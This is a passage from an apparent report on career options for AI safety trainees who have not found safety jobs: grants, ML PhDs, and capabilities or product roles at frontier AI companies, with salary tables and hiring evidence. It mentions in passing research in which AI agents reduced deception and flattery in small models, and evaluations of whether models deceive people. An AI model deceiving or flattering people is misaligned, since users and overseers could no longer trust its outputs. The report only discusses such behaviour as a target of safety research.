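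Meanwhile, trainees use up their savings, and their unfinished work loses value. The developer who won the bounty found that a project could become outdated within weeks because a team at Google or OpenAI had run something similar, and advised keeping projects to one or two months.

A long grant can also keep someone working on a subject that doesn't suit them. Jay Bailey's *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* (2024) describes leaving MATS, taking up interpretability, and trying unsuccessfully to return to the programme under a different mentor. The attempt convinced Bailey, a software engineer, that interpretability research was a bad fit, but Bailey had already accepted six months' funding to do it. The project went better once Bailey left the analysis to a collaborator and took over the engineering. Near the end of the grant year, Bailey applied for jobs in model evaluation,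 got far in Apollo Research's hiring process, and was hired by the UK government task force that became the AI Security Institute.

Bailey and the researcher in *Retrospective* each took most of a year to find a job, and the developer had spent more than two years without the job they wanted. Three people who chose to write about their searches are a poor guide to the usual wait, and their accounts leave out people who gave up quietly. The nearest thing to systematic data is MATS's follow-up of its 2024 extension, but it stopped after five months, so it doesn't show how many of those still without a job found one later. BlueDot asks its grantees for a final report and sometimes a follow-up, so it could publish the share who are in safety jobs a year after their grant ends.

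Without such figures, people have to decide for themselves in advance when to stop trying. Bailey's rule was to leave the field after failing to find a job and being refused funding twice.

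## Machine learning PhDs

A PhD in machine learning can support a trainee who hasn't found a safety role for longer than any fellowship or grant. It takes four to six years, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*. For most of that time, a funded student has an income, a supervisor, colleagues and some computing power.

A PhD may also add a safety researcher without taking one of the few safety jobs. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by a safety researcher who quit a PhD in Germany, lists this as a good reason to do one. The student may take a place that would otherwise go to someone with no interest in safety, whereas a job at a safety organisation would otherwise go to another committed applicant. This partly answers EA Funds' complaint that the field trains people for jobs that don't exist, but only until the student graduates.

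Nobody has published a count of how many unplaced graduates go on to a machine learning PhD. In MATS's follow-up of its 2024 extension, four of 18 people (22%) were in a PhD. Two of the 18 had made a PhD their first choice and got it. MATS describes these two as "entering or continuing" a PhD, so some of the four may have started theirs before the fellowship.

### What the years are good for

The main argument for a PhD is that it trains research leads, who come up with ideas, choose between them and decide what to do when results arrive. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, say that becoming a research lead typically takes around five years. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often tell at once that it is a dead end. A student who proposes an idea every week therefore gets feedback far more often than someone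 working alone, who has to finish a project to learn whether the idea was good.

The German ex-student describes almost the opposite. Projects dragged on for months or years, and students might get one meeting a week with a supervisor who wasn't an expert in their area. Both accounts are believable because supervisors vary so much. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has no PhD, told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that the most famous supervisors are often the worst because they have no time. Nearly everyone who advises on PhDs recommends asking a supervisor's current students what the supervisor is like.

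People also disagree about whether academia teaches good habits. One reader of the article by Gleave and colleagues objected that many PhDs reward obscure writing and sometimes fraud, and that almost any other job would be better preparation than a PhD under a bad supervisor. The reply was that even a mediocre PhD drills students in basics such as comparing a method with a baseline, repeating each experiment and reporting confidence intervals. Safety research by people without that training often lacks these basics.

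The drawbacks of a PhD are low pay and, for many students, poor mental health. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge both but suspect that independent researchers fare about as badly. They don't recommend a PhD to people who want to be research engineers, who would learn faster on a good engineering team. That group includes many of the fellows who worried about their lack of engineering experience.

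### Safety groups, tolerant groups and fixed projects

How much safety work a student does depends mostly on the research group. In a group that works on safety, students learn to judge whether a result would matter for safety as well as whether an experiment will work. Such groups are concentrated in a few places. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* is a late-2024 post for people who had just finished programmes like MATS or ARENA. Its readers named Berkeley, Toronto and the Boston universities. One reader also listed several British doctoral centres, including one in safe and trusted AI at King's College London, and put their acceptance rate at about 10%.

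In a general machine learning group, a relaxed supervisor who knows little about safety may still let a student work on it. The student then has to learn elsewhere which problems matter, for instance by visiting a safety hub or interning on a company's safety team. The need to publish also pushes students towards whatever reviewers like. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* describes academics whose first question about a project was whether it would make a popular paper.

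Other students have little choice of topic because a professor hires them to carry out a project that already has a grant. If the project aims to make models more powerful, the student is doing capabilities research. This may have little effect on frontier models, since universities have little computing power, but the student loses the freedom that makes a PhD attractive. Gleave and colleagues think it is fine to spend the early years on other people's ideas, including ideas unrelated to safety. That advice is reasonable for a student who expects to have a decade, but much riskier for one who expects to have three years.

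Limited computing power also restricts safety research. The German ex-student regularly dropped ideas for lack of it, but noted that academics can still do interpretability, build benchmarks or look for ways to make models misbehave. Academics often can't study the internals of the most advanced models, because companies keep them private.

### Getting in

80,000 Hours suggests that an applicant to a top-20 machine learning PhD probably needs something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference, which may take a year or two of work as a research assistant. A late-stage fellowship can provide both a paper and a referee, so its graduates have a much better chance of admission than people who have only taken an online course.

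*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* argues that graduates without firm plans should apply even if they are unsure they want a PhD. Applying takes between a few days and a few weeks of full-time work, and each university charges around $80. Many deadlines fall in mid-December for a start the following September, so applicants have most of a year after applying to find something better. The post's author applied while undecided, got several good offers, and later became keener on doing a PhD. A reader added that studying in the United States is one of the easier ways for a foreigner to get long-term permission to work there, which matters to the many fellows with visa problems.

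The long wait is also a drawback. Someone who finishes a fellowship in January and hasn't applied will wait about twenty months to start, unless they find one of the British programmes that accept self-funded students in the spring.

### What employers think of doctorates

Safety employers seem to care less about the degree than about what the candidate did while getting it. The people MATS interviewed ranked credentials, and even publications, below having worked with a candidate. They gave little weight to most academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant", and much more to a detailed assessment from a safety researcher they knew. A student supervised by such a researcher therefore has a large advantage over an equally good student in a group they don't know.

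Several years of self-directed research in a PhD would also show better than a fellowship whether someone can work independently. Organisations look for people who can, because they are short of senior staff to supervise juniors. Several told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to tell who can work independently and who performs well only under close supervision.

Some technical posts require a doctorate, though many don't. 80,000 Hours reports that the vast majority of research leads have one, which makes a PhD "practically the default" for that job. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who get into good PhD programmes might have become research leads anyway, and MATS began only in the winter of 2021–22, so older researchers could not have trained there. Two prominent exceptions are Nanda and the head of Anthropic's interpretability team, neither of whom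 has a graduate degree, according to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*.

80,000 Hours quotes two hiring tests for engineers, neither of which mentions degrees. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted people who could fix a very serious bug in a major software library within a few weeks. Both tests are several years old, and AI coding tools have since made them much easier to pass. Government agencies tend to care more about credentials, and a professorship requires a PhD.

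A doctorate in another subject does not seem to be enough to move into AI safety. Twelve of the 26 people who finished ARENA's mid-2026 bootcamp had a PhD or were working towards one, including eight who were doctoral students when they arrived. ARENA says that a large share of the group were academics hoping to leave academia for AI safety, from fields that included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. They already had research training and came to learn machine learning. Some researchers are therefore trying to leave academia while some unplaced graduates of safety programmes are returning to it, though this is weak evidence on whether a PhD on AI safety is worth doing.

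### The timing argument

The most common objection to a PhD today is that it takes too long. Someone who applies this winter would start in September 2027 and finish between 2031 and 2033. If AI can do the work of top researchers before then, the student will have trained for a job that machines already do, and companies and governments may have made the most important decisions without them. Some of the objection's premises are much stronger than others.

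One is that AI able to do this research will arrive before the student finishes. In November 2026, the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that all its authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. That could be before the student's first term. In May, 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* cited leading researchers who gave a 60% chance that AI would begin automating AI research by the end of 2028.

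Other forecasts give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports when forecasters expect AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century. The median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. AI could automate machine learning research long before it reached that point, so the two sets of forecasts conflict less than they seem to. A student can't safely plan around either date alone.

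Another premise is that research training loses most of its value once AI can do research. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that plans whose results come after transformative AI are likely to be badly disrupted. Some research has already been automated. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work on ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

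But those problems were already well defined, and a PhD is supposed to teach people to find and define new ones. The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors to run experiments within two to five years, but more people with the judgement to choose research directions and manage AI systems. If they are right, automation makes a PhD more useful for students who develop their own ideas and less useful for those who carry out a supervisor's. Automation might eventually replace that judgement too, and then neither kind of PhD would help much.

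### What a PhD has to deliver, and when

PhD students spend most of their time on research and can publish from the first year, so the weakest premise is that they contribute nothing until graduation. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Alex Lawsen, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, calls the idea that a PhD simply delays a career by its full length "badly wrong".

In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd says that a year of training that makes someone 20% more productive makes up for the time it took after roughly four or five years. To apply the same reasoning to a PhD, suppose it lasts *d* years, during which the student does a share *s* of the useful work they would have done in a safety job, and that afterwards they are more productive by a fraction *g*. Over *T* years, the job produces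 *T* years' worth of work, and the PhD route produces *s* × *d* + (1 + *g*) × (*T* − *d*). The two are equal when *T* = *d* × (1 + *g* − *s*) / *g*.

For Todd's example the answer is six years from the start of the training, or five from the end. For a five-year PhD it varies enormously:

| Useful work during the PhD, compared with a safety job | Years to break even if 20% more productive afterwards | If twice as productive | If three times as productive |
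|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Half as much | 17.5 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| 80% as much | 10 | 6 | 5.5 |

A PhD that produces no safety work takes at least seven and a half years to break even, even if it triples the student's productivity. One spent mostly on useful safety research can break even soon after it ends. The choice of research group therefore matters even more for people who expect AI to advance quickly. The table also counts every year equally, while Todd expects the years just before and after the arrival of AGI to matter most. A student might spend those years at a university, without access to the most important models.

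Unplaced graduates, however, are not choosing between a PhD and a safety job. A PhD compares better than the table suggests if they would otherwise spend a year on unsuccessful applications, but worse if they could take an engineering job that would get them into a safety team within a year or two.

Current advice reflects these differences. 80,000 Hours says in its guide that a person's fit with a particular PhD probably matters more than when transformative AI arrives. But parts of the guide date from 2023, and it treats transformative AI as plausible by the end of the 2030s. Todd now gives less weight to building skills than before, but still recommends planning over five or ten years. Todd's examples, retraining in machine learning and moving into policy, can take about a year. Gleave and colleagues say that training as a research lead looks unattractive to someone who expects transformative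 AI within five years, but much better to someone who expects it in ten.

### Leaving early

Students can also respond to faster progress by leaving. Nanda told Wiblin that people wrongly assume they have to finish, and that a student who gets a better research job already has what they wanted from the PhD. Nanda had recently persuaded Josh Engels, an interpretability PhD student, to drop out a few years early and join the DeepMind team. Students who are less sure can often take a year's leave and return if the job goes badly.

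Engels had already done what Nanda called "really fantastic work" on the team's own subject. A student two years into an unrelated project would have much less to show an employer, and would return to the same job market they couldn't get into before. Quitting is also hard. Before starting, the German ex-student had resolved to review the decision later, and credits that resolution with making it possible to leave. This person thinks many others stay because quitting feels like failure. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* warns that dropping out can upset a supervisor and harm the wider safety community. For example, a professor who has lost two students to AI companies may hesitate to take a third from the same fellowship.

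## Capabilities and product jobs at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies pay several times what a fellowship does, and few places are better for learning how large models work. But they are hard to get into and mostly want engineering experience that safety programmes don't provide. Non-safety work there may also speed up the technology the trainee set out to make safer, a drawback that most PhDs and second fellowships don't have.

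Some graduates apply for these jobs deliberately. Others apply for safety jobs, and the company steers them elsewhere. 80,000 Hours reports in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised August 2024) that companies have suggested that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles during the hiring process. Someone who has had a year of rejections may find such a suggestion hard to refuse.

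### Which skills transfer

ARENA's main subjects are transformers, reinforcement learning and evaluations, and all three are useful outside safety teams.

Knowledge of transformers is relevant to pretraining jobs. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* is a job on the London part of the team that develops the company's next large language models. Another Anthropic listing, *Research Engineer, Pretraining*, includes visualising attention patterns, which show what earlier text a model draws on at each point. Anyone who has studied mechanistic interpretability will have seen such visualisations. But the same engineers also run training jobs across thousands of chips and design systems that keep going when some chips fail, which five weeks of coding exercises don't teach.

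Reinforcement learning skills suit Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Universes* role. The team builds realistic simulated settings in which models practise long tasks, cope with interruptions and deal with vague instructions, as well as tests of whether the models have really improved. Anthropic's model evaluations team does more of this testing, and its results influence how the company trains its models. Someone who learned on a safety course to test whether a model deceives people could use much the same methods to test whether it has become better at programming.

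The bigger obstacle is experience. Anthropic looks for "good research taste or senior technical experience" in candidates for its Universes team, and prefers people who have already trained or tested large language models in industry. Its *Staff Infrastructure Engineer, Pre-training* job also has a senior title. MATS fellows are mostly earlier in their careers. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, gave their median age as 27 in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution interview from around the start of 2026. He said about 20% had no bachelor's degree yet and about 15% had a PhD.

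### What the jobs pay

Anthropic publishes a salary range with each vacancy and adds equity. Its main safety vacancy in San Francisco is *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, and it had raised the salary range for that job by March 2026. The London equivalent is *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026). A post-training vacancy appeared on the jobs site of Index Ventures, an investor. Post-training is everything a company does to a model after pretraining, such as teaching it to follow instructions.

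| Job at Anthropic | Annual salary | When advertised |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research, San Francisco | $315,000–$340,000 | January 2026 |
| Alignment research, San Francisco | $350,000–$500,000 | March 2026 |
| Alignment research, London | £250,000–£270,000 | February 2026 |
| Training environments (Universes) | $500,000–$850,000 | January 2026 |
| Pretraining | $350,000–$850,000 | June 2026 |
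| Post-training | $350,000–$500,000 | July 2026 |

In January, the lowest salary for building training environments was $160,000 higher than the highest salary for alignment research. But by the later figures, salaries for alignment, pretraining and post-training all start at $350,000, although pretraining can pay far more at the top. A junior engineer would probably start near the bottom of the range, so they would have little financial reason to prefer pretraining to alignment.

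The gap between these salaries and trainee pay is much larger. The MATS stipend is equivalent to $76,800 a year plus housing, so the lowest of these San Francisco salaries since March is about four and a half times the stipend before tax. These salaries are all for research and engineering posts at one company, though, so they give little indication of what a product manager or a recruiter earns.

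### How hiring differs

Safety and capabilities vacancies list similar requirements. Anthropic interviews in Python for both alignment and post-training roles, and asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. Kidd said that some companies now let candidates use AI tools in coding interviews, since they would use them all the time in the job.

For alignment research, Anthropic wants significant engineering experience, some experience of empirical AI research and some familiarity with safety. A fellowship can provide only the last two. It is less of an advantage for capabilities jobs, where engineering experience matters more. A mentor's recommendation probably also carries less weight, because the manager of a pretraining team may never have heard of the mentor.

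Safety teams have fewer vacancies, and a good applicant can be rejected because of timing. Anthropic asks alignment applicants which teams interest them, and doesn't proceed if none of those teams is hiring. Kidd said that the alignment science team was tripling in size each year, but one of its managers had 18 direct reports, and teams with so many people per manager want recruits who can soon lead others. These teams have money and vacancies but find few applicants who are good enough.

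### Whether graduates can get in

The best evidence that frontier AI companies are not an easy fallback is MATS's follow-up of 18 extension fellows, which found no clear success among those aiming for these companies. Several had tried and failed, and at least one of them was out of work. Some fellows had considered jobs outside safety before the extension ended. Of the 16 who gave their plans near the end, a little over half named an existing organisation as their second choice, and MATS's description of that group includes capabilities and general engineering jobs.

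Eighteen people are too few to show that the companies don't hire trainees. Around the same time, another MATS alumnus reported pausing a PhD to join a safety team at Anthropic. A large share of Anthropic's own fellows have since joined the company, which is the best evidence from the later period. But they joined to work on safety, after the company could watch them work for months, so their hiring doesn't show that someone without a safety offer could get a capabilities job there.

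A few trainees have taken capabilities jobs at frontier AI companies, including two MATS alumni who were working on pretraining at Anthropic in 2024. One of them also worked on alignment. Neither said whether the job was a fallback, a first choice or a step towards something else. Clay's low estimate for non-safety roles at frontier companies suggests that such moves are uncommon, but it is unclear whether this is because few people apply or because few applicants succeed. No programme has published how many of its graduates applied for these jobs and were turned down.

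In the May 2026 interview with Benjamin Todd on The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz said that the companies were hiring a lot but that jobs there were still very competitive. Todd advised people to ask a company's staff what they would study if they had three months to prepare for a particular job.

If a safety team rejects someone for weak engineering, a pretraining team probably will too. Capabilities work is a more realistic fallback for strong engineers who narrowly missed a safety job or applied when the right team wasn't hiring. These engineers also have the best chance of getting a safety job if they keep trying.

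### Which jobs speed up AI most directly

Almost every job at a frontier company helps it to build more powerful AI in some way, but some do so through many more steps than others. From the most direct to the least, the main kinds of work are:

| Kind of work | How it speeds up AI |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Makes the next model more capable through more computing power, better data or better methods |
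| Post-training | Makes a pretrained model better at reasoning, using tools and carrying out long tasks |
| Infrastructure | Makes training runs and experiments faster and more reliable, including those of safety researchers |
| Product | Brings in customers, whose payments fund more training |
| Support functions, such as recruitment, finance and communications | Help the company to grow and raise money |

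80,000 Hours also ranks scaling up models highest. In 2024 it thought fine-tuning and other work after pretraining contributed less, because the next generation of models would depend mainly on greater scale, better data and better algorithms. That gap has since narrowed, as companies now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning on long, difficult tasks. Anthropic wants its Universes team to build training environments "far beyond what models can do today", so a job there should rank close to pretraining work.

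Job titles can also mislead. An infrastructure engineer on the pretraining team contributes to the next model about as directly as the researchers do, and much more directly than an infrastructure engineer who maintains internal tools for the whole company.

A recruiter who brings in ten excellent pretraining engineers may speed up AI more than any one of them. This may be why 80,000 Hours doesn't treat business jobs as a safe alternative to capabilities research. It also recommends avoiding sales, fundraising, human resources and operations, unless the applicant trusts the company enough to "feel awesome" about it being a force for good.

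### The disputed cases

Post-training is the hardest kind of work to classify, because companies use the same methods to make models safer and more useful. Engineers in the post-training job on Index Ventures' site improve techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. Their work affects the "quality, safety, and capabilities" of the models customers use. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly for safety, and it then helped turn language models into popular products.

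Anthropic's *Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning* role is closer to safety. The person hired trains models to be more honest, reason better about moral questions and have a good character. This also makes the models more attractive to customers, but the main aim is to get them to behave as their makers intend. Under this report's definitions, the role is safety work with a capabilities side effect, provided the behaviour it improves matters for severe risks.

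Evaluation work can count as safety work if the company uses the results to decide on safeguards, or as capabilities work if it uses them to choose what to train next. The same engineer might measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon and whether it can complete a day's programming. People on Anthropic's model evaluations team work with both training and safety teams, so an applicant would have to ask how much time they would spend with each.

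Kidd doubts that anyone can completely separate safety work from capabilities work, and told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". Kidd compared AI to a plane that people won't board until they can steer it, after which they want a faster engine. This is a good reason to expect side effects from safety research, but jobs still differ, since a pretraining engineer speeds up AI on purpose. An applicant can ask whether the team would work on a change that made the model more capable but no safer, which only a capabilities team would have reason to do.

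### Skills and savings

The best reason to take one of these jobs is what a person would learn. 80,000 Hours considers frontier companies among the best places in the world to learn about AI, and thinks this can matter more than a junior employee's immediate impact. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* adds that skilled colleagues and mentors speed up a person's work and development. That essay is about safety jobs at frontier companies, but an engineer on a product team would also get much of this benefit.

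A capabilities or product job at a frontier AI company would give trainees the engineering experience that many fellows on the MATS extension worried they lacked. One MATS alumnus thought they might have become a better engineer if they had stayed in their machine learning job, where the technical problems were harder, instead of joining the programme.

That alumnus's old job may not have been at a frontier company, and much of this experience is available elsewhere. 80,000 Hours suggests working at companies that build products with AI but don't advance the most capable models, or as a software engineer at a large technology firm. These jobs teach less about the newest models, but for someone who mainly needs to become a better engineer, they offer much of the benefit with less of the harm. They may also be easier to get.

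Savings are another advantage. Two years on a frontier company's salary could support someone through a long period of independent research or a badly paid charity job, and some people donate much of what they earn. But companies often reward people for staying, at least for the first few years, and some employees then leave later than they think they should. 80,000 Hours and others call this "golden handcuffs". Governments and independent evaluators may also hesitate to hire someone who still holds equity in a company they are supposed to check.

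### Moving to a safety team later

Many people who take these jobs hope to transfer to safety teams. In principle, employees have an advantage over outside applicants because safety managers prefer people they have worked with. 80,000 Hours says a researcher or engineer may be able to spend some working hours with a safety-focused group. After a few months, the employee would have roughly what a fellowship provides, plus experience with the company's systems.

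MATS found in interviews that companies rely largely on existing engineers to build proven safety methods into their products. This is the best evidence that companies do hire internally, and this work suits someone coming from post-training or infrastructure. But the finding doesn't show that a product engineer can move into exploratory alignment research, where managers look for research experience.

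Nobody seems to have published how many employees transfer, how long it takes or how many requests are refused. In the best-known moves, people left the company, and most of them already had safety or governance jobs. Seven OpenAI employees left in 2021 to found Anthropic, partly over differences about safety. Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and now co-leads alignment science at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives two more examples. Jade Leung led governance at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo was a policy researcher at OpenAI before founding the AI Futures Project.

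These cases show that experience at a frontier company can lead to influential safety work elsewhere, but they are poor evidence that an engineer who joins a product team will be able to transfer to safety. An engineer hoping to do so should find out before accepting the job whether anyone from the team has moved to safety and whether their manager would allow it. If the answer to both is no, the job is worth taking only for its other benefits.

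### Influence from inside

Some people argue that companies need employees who worry about catastrophic risks, even outside safety teams. Such employees can raise concerns with colleagues, report dangerous conduct or resign publicly. Todd discussed a version known as "ten people on the inside". It holds that even in a reckless company, a few people might achieve a lot by making the easiest safety improvements, because these are likely to bring the largest gains.

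Some evidence suggests that staff can change what a company does. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI responded with clarifications and commitments after employees raised concerns about its political activities. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back after most employees threatened to leave. The employees had great power when they acted together, but they used it to restore a chief executive whom the board had accused of dishonesty, which is not the kind of influence that advocates of working inside AI companies have in mind.

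A worried minority has had less success. OpenAI publicly promised its superalignment team 20% of its computing power, but the team reportedly didn't get it. Several senior safety staff resigned in spring 2024, and the company then dissolved the team. If the leaders of a prominent safety team couldn't get the resources they were promised, a new engineer on a billing system is unlikely to change the company's priorities.

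People who leave these companies aren't always free to speak about them. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed. It ended the practice after a public outcry.

Todd thinks most people can't keep working for a company whose mission they disagree with and tend to quit within a couple of years. Todd says nearly everyone at OpenAI who was especially concerned about safety has left. 80,000 Hours therefore considers influence a possible bonus but a weak main reason to join. It advises employees to spend almost all their time doing their own job well, since colleagues listen more to criticism from a high performer. A junior employee may therefore have to do a lot of capabilities work before colleagues listen to their concerns, and may care less about those concerns by then.

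### The harm done in the meantime

The main argument against these jobs is that most of them are meant to speed up AI progress, and faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. 80,000 Hours calls this argument "very powerful" but makes exceptions.

One common reply is that a single person makes almost no difference. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours compared one extra researcher with the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2021. By that comparison, the newcomer adds one part in 6,000 to the field, while their new skills would add much more to safety because that field is so small. But most conference authors have little effect on frontier models. If a company's pretraining team had 100 people, one more would add 1% to it, a share 60 times as large. This is a share of one company's work, not the whole industry's, but that company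 is among the few that matter most.

Another reply is that someone else would take the job anyway, so the harm is only the difference between the trainee and the next candidate. A trainee who gets 10% more done than that candidate adds a tenth of a year's work for each year in the job if the company would have filled the post at once, but a whole year's work if the post would have stayed empty for a year. 80,000 Hours thinks the second case is often closer to the truth, because high salaries and rapid hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent. It also thinks that people shouldn't do harmful work just because others would.

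The argument that taking a capabilities job does less harm if the next candidate is nearly as good also applies to safety jobs. The next candidate for a safety post may be nearly as good too, and then the trainee's planned move to safety, which is the main reason for taking the capabilities job, would achieve less than they hope.

The last reply depends on the employer. If powerful AI is coming anyway, it may be better for a careful company to lead, and Todd doesn't rule out helping such a company win. People's views on this largely depend on how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they think anyone can stop AI development. Someone who thinks safety research is hopeless without a long pause will see little good in any job at these companies, while someone who expects powerful AI to arrive regardless and probably go well will be much more willing to join. The overall benefit or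 harm also depends on how many trainees take these jobs and what they do later.

Todd also warns that it is suspiciously convenient to conclude that the most useful thing you can do is take a well-paid job at a famous, fast-growing company. Todd wants people who join to have a concrete strategy, write down in advance what would make them reconsider, and tell friends who will hold them to it. An unplaced graduate might name the skill they need, the safety team they hope to join, and the date by which they will leave if they are making progress on neither.

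### The dispute over the 80,000 Hours job board

80,000 Hours picks vacancies for a job board that many people in the field use, and critics have long objected to its listings at frontier companies. One critic complained privately, then publicly, about listings such as IT support at OpenAI and technical product management at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours removed a software engineering job that seemed more focused on capabilities than when it was first listed. It kept most of the others, arguing that even a non-safety job at one of these companies could be the best next step for some readers.

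After the resignations at OpenAI, *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, a forum post from July 2024, called for the board to drop the company altogether, accusing it of recklessness, manipulation and neglect of meaningful safety work. The post accepted that some people might still be right to work there, but argued that charities shouldn't give the company free help with recruitment. It also opposed listing Anthropic, but presented that case as less clear.

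80,000 Hours had already limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. It replied that a listing didn't endorse the employer, and that protecting powerful models from theft was useful even at a reckless company. Critics answered that when a charity "handpicked" jobs for their impact, readers would naturally take a listing as an endorsement. Some suggested a separate section for employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse. Another reader instead wanted it to recommend the most useful jobs and say bluntly what was wrong with the companies. 80,000 Hours rewrote its warnings.

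They also disagreed about how an outsider can recognise a safety job. The duties for one alignment post at OpenAI were mostly ordinary machine learning engineering, and a critic thought there was a 60% chance that it was really a capabilities job. 80,000 Hours relied more on OpenAI's description of the team, and said it would reconsider if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year. This test is reasonable, but the result would come too late for anyone who had already taken the job.

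80,000 Hours has since stated its policy more firmly. It does not list capabilities roles at frontier companies. It also excludes jobs it considers harmful, even if a conscientious person might do less damage in them than someone else, and jobs in which a person could do good only by working badly. Barnes, who leads the job board, says that every job listed mainly for what people can learn from it carries the label "Career development". The rules exclude pretraining jobs but leave room for argument about post-training, evaluation and policy. They will not satisfy critics who believe that nobody can align superintelligent AI and who therefore think even safety teams serve to make dangerous companies look responsible.

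The charity's written advice is a little more permissive than its job board. Koehler (2024), announcing the revised article for 80,000 Hours, said that events of the previous year had made the charity more concerned about frontier companies, but that it still thought some people should work at them. The article advises against most non-safety jobs, except for people who strongly trust the company. It also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

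## Whether safety training adds to the capabilities workforce

Some people now doing capabilities work probably wouldn't be doing it if they hadn't attended a safety training programme. Programmes recruit people by arguing that advanced AI could be catastrophic, then teach them to train and test models and introduce them to researchers at frontier AI companies. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, the most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 people) and a stronger CV (30). Both are as useful for getting a job in pretraining as for getting one in safety. If enough graduates take pretraining jobs, the programmes could speed up the development of the technology they warn about.

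According to the available figures, programmes send many more people into safety than into capabilities. They therefore do more good than harm unless safety work is nearly worthless or actively harmful. Some well-informed people believe it is one or the other, so the disagreement is more about what graduates who go into safety achieve than about how many go into capabilities.

### Filters on who gets in

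MATS has explained its precautions in the most detail. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023) describes three filters: selecting for motive, limiting where the programme advertises, and keeping pay low.

MATS looked for applicants who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. It asked them difficult questions about AI safety and expected them to know as much as someone who had taken BlueDot's introductory course. This screening puts off people who just want a machine learning internship, but it tests knowledge and effort more directly than motive, and an ambitious applicant can study for it. The introductory course was easy to get into, with BlueDot making offers to 342 of 450 applicants (76%) in 2022.

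MATS also advertised mainly where people already cared about the subject, by word of mouth, in AI safety chat groups, on two forums and on specialist job boards. Around the start of 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS had begun marketing itself more widely and had sponsored both the podcast and NeurIPS, a conference that many capabilities researchers attend. Wider advertising lets in more uncommitted people, but they include those whose careers a programme could change most. People who hear about a fellowship on a safety forum might well have entered the field anyway, while someone who hears about it at NeurIPS might otherwise have spent a career on capabilities.

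The third filter is pay. *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* argues that programmes should pay less than technology internships, even if they are harder to get into, because accepting lower pay is a "costly signal" of good motives. MATS cut its stipend from $50 an hour to $40 before its summer 2023 programme, and then to $30 for the following winter after 85% of the alumni it surveyed said they would accept that. The first cut was meant to fund more places, so the filter was partly a side effect of a tight budget. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* offered $5,000 a month, and the stipend for January 2027 is back to about $40 an hour.

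A trainee's willingness to accept low pay is weaker evidence of commitment to safety than it seems. Three months at $30 an hour is a sacrifice for someone who will go on to a small charity, but someone who hopes to earn $350,000 at a frontier company can accept it as a good investment. Low pay also puts off committed people who have children or debts.

All three filters work only when a fellow joins. A fellow can be sincerely worried about AI at that point and still take a capabilities job after a year of rejections.

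### The eight-to-one figure

In 2023 Kidd thought it "very unlikely" that a MATS cohort would produce even one to five ordinary capabilities researchers, but a later estimate from MATS suggests that this has happened. The estimate, given in a comment under Bergal (2026), *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, is based on MATS's long-run career data and puts eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities.

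The commenter was almost certainly Kidd, since the comment refers to "our alumni" and updates Kidd's 2023 estimate with the words "I now think". MATS's published surveys don't contain this ratio. In the 2024 survey, 35 people were in alignment jobs or internships and one was in capabilities. The 2025 results have no separate category for capabilities.

The figures may differ because the newer one includes people who ignored the survey, includes alumni who changed jobs after answering it, or uses a broader definition of capabilities. Eight to one is still the better figure to use, because MATS has little reason to exaggerate how many of its alumni work on capabilities. Clay's LinkedIn study also found more people in safety, about 18 for each one in a non-safety role at a frontier company.

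If about 80% of MATS's first 446 fellows went into safety, an eight-to-one ratio of safety to capabilities implies that about 45 went into capabilities, or about five per cohort. That is the top of the range Kidd had thought very unlikely. Kidd also told the podcast that about 98% of alumni were employed in some way, so about 18% would be working outside safety, more than half of them in capabilities. Capabilities work may therefore be the usual destination for MATS alumni who leave safety.

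### How much one safety researcher offsets

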